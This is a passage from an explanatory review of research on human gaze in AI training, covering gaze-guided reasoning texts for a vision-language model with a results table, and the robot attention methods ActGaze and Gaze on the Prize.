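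The trained model learned from gaze indirectly, through text written by a larger model. The larger model received the image, the question and a list of *fixations*, the points where the person's eyes had paused. Without access to the correct answer, it wrote out its reasoning and gave image coordinates for each thing it mentioned. Sarch and colleagues sampled 25 attempts per trial and discarded those with wrong answers, contradictions or needless repetition. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, to reproduce the remaining texts from the image and question alone. They used 6,411 trials for training and kept 698 for testing.

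The versions differed in how the large model had to use the fixations. In one, it had to write a reasoning step for every fixation. In another, it could select some of them but add no other points. In the version Sarch and colleagues recommend, the Gaze-Guided Reasoner, the fixations were a flexible prior. The large model could ignore any of them and add points of its own, and it was told to trust the image if the fixations disagreed with it.

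Reinforcement learning followed this supervised training, with a reward for correct answers and a small one for the right format, but none for looking where people look.

| Use of gaze in the training texts | Accuracy, supervised | Gaze match, supervised | Accuracy, after reinforcement | Gaze match, after reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before training | 55.5% | 0.46 | – | – |
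| Raw fixations mixed with the person's spoken comments | 50.2% | 0.96 | 63.3% | 1.02 |
| Every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| Every fixation, taken from the wrong trial | 55.8% | 0.01 | – | – |
| A selection of the fixations | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
| No gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| Gaze as a flexible prior | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |

Accuracy is the average over six benchmarks. The gaze match measures, in bits per fixation, how well the points a model mentions predict where people looked. A score of 0 is chance level, and each extra bit makes a typical human fixation twice as likely under the prediction. One half of a person's fixations predicts the other half with a score of 1.97.

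After supervised training, the model that had learned from every fixation matched human gaze best, but it was hardly more accurate than the original model and no better than a model trained on fixations from the wrong pictures. People look back at the same places partly because they can't hold a whole chart in memory, a limitation that a model with access to the entire image doesn't have. The model trained on every fixation learned to do this anyway, and looping over the same evidence often confused it.

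The gap between 55.9 and 65.3 per cent could come partly from a difference in procedure. For the versions that used every fixation or a selection of them, the large model described each fixated spot, judged its relevance, and then wrote its reasoning. For the flexible prior and the no-gaze version, it wrote everything in one step. Comparisons within each pair are therefore fairer. Letting the large model leave out fixations raised accuracy by 6.9 points, and adding gaze as a flexible prior raised it by 1.1.

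So being free to disregard the gaze mattered more than having it. A shuffled version of the flexible prior still reached 63.4 per cent, which suggests that a model that can disregard gaze can recover from most of the harm of misleading gaze. The three gaze versions also ranked in the same order with two other base models, Gemma 3 4B and MiMo-VL-7B. Sarch and colleagues did not report a no-gaze version for either, so the evidence for the small advantage of gaze over no gaze comes from only one model.

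Reinforcement learning removed that advantage, and both models finished at 68.8 per cent. It used about 117,000 examples, many times the number of gaze trials, which may be why the advantage didn't last. It also brought the no-gaze model closer to human gaze, from 0.71 to 0.99, although the model wasn't rewarded for this. Evidently, getting the answer right requires looking at some of the same things people look at.

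The gaze-trained model still worked differently from the no-gaze model. Its score of 1.15 was clearly higher. GPT-6.1-Sol, another AI model, judged one point from each of 1,500 answers and found it on or near its target 84.1 per cent of the time, compared with 79.8 per cent for the no-gaze model. Two people checked 100 of these judgements, and each agreed with 90. The gaze-trained model also explored the image more before it answered, while the no-gaze model spent more of its reasoning checking an answer it already had.

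In the end, the eye tracking did not improve the answers, but it gave slightly more reliable pointers to someone who wants to check an answer against the picture.

### Learning where to look without a person

An agent can also find out what matters by experiment. *ActGaze* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a robot model that has already learned a task from 200 demonstrations. It hides one camera view or blurs a small region, and measures how much worse the model predicts the demonstrated movement. The more the error grows, the more important the view or region is. A small network learns to predict these importance scores, and further training penalises the robot model when its attention differs from them. This works like the gaze penalty, except that the target comes from the model itself.

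The method raised success from 77.0 to 91.5 per cent across 200 trials on four tasks that need great precision, such as pushing a 4.6-millimetre hose into a 5-millimetre opening. The share of the model's attention on regions that people had marked as relevant rose from 16.3 to 35.7 per cent, although training never used those marks. On two of the tasks, the method succeeded in 87.5 per cent of trials, compared with 55.0 and 62.5 per cent for two methods that learned from boxes drawn by an object detector. A box around a whole object may be too coarse when the robot needs to find the edge of a hole.

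*Gaze on the Prize* (Lee, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) uses reward instead of demonstrations to teach an agent where to look. The agent looks through one oval window, which it can move and stretch. The training method compares stored images that look alike but came from attempts with different total rewards, and adjusts the window until it covers the part that differs. For the watering robot, two views of the plant might be almost identical except for the water level in the can. One attempt earned 16 and the other 0, so the window should move to the can.

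On simulated robot tasks, an ordinary agent needed up to 2.52 times as many steps as this one to reach a 50 per cent success rate. The advantage was small on easy tasks and largest on hard or cluttered ones. The extra computation slowed each step, but on a task where the researchers measured running time, this agent still reached 50 per cent success in 80 per cent of the time the ordinary agent took.

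Both methods have gaps that a person could fill. Lee and colleagues point out that their method needs attempts that earn different rewards. If the watering robot has never watered the plant, every attempt has earned 0, so the method has nothing to compare. A person, however, can look at the can before the robot has ever succeeded.

ActGaze needs a first model that already relies on roughly the right cues because, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, it inherits that model's biases. If a car had learned to brake when the dashboard light came on, blurring the light would make its predictions much worse, so ActGaze would mark the light as important and train the car to attend to it even more. Repeating the procedure wouldn't help, because each round starts from the previous model. A driver's gaze could correct the mistake because it doesn't depend on what the car has learned.

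It is unclear how often this matters in practice. GazeAct and ActGaze both started from the robot model π0.5 and improved it by 10.5 and 14.5 points respectively, but on different robots and tasks. Neither group tested its method against the other's. It would be useful to train both methods on the same demonstrations, half of them with a misleading cue in view. If human gaze adds something that a model can't learn without it, the benefit should be clearest in that half.
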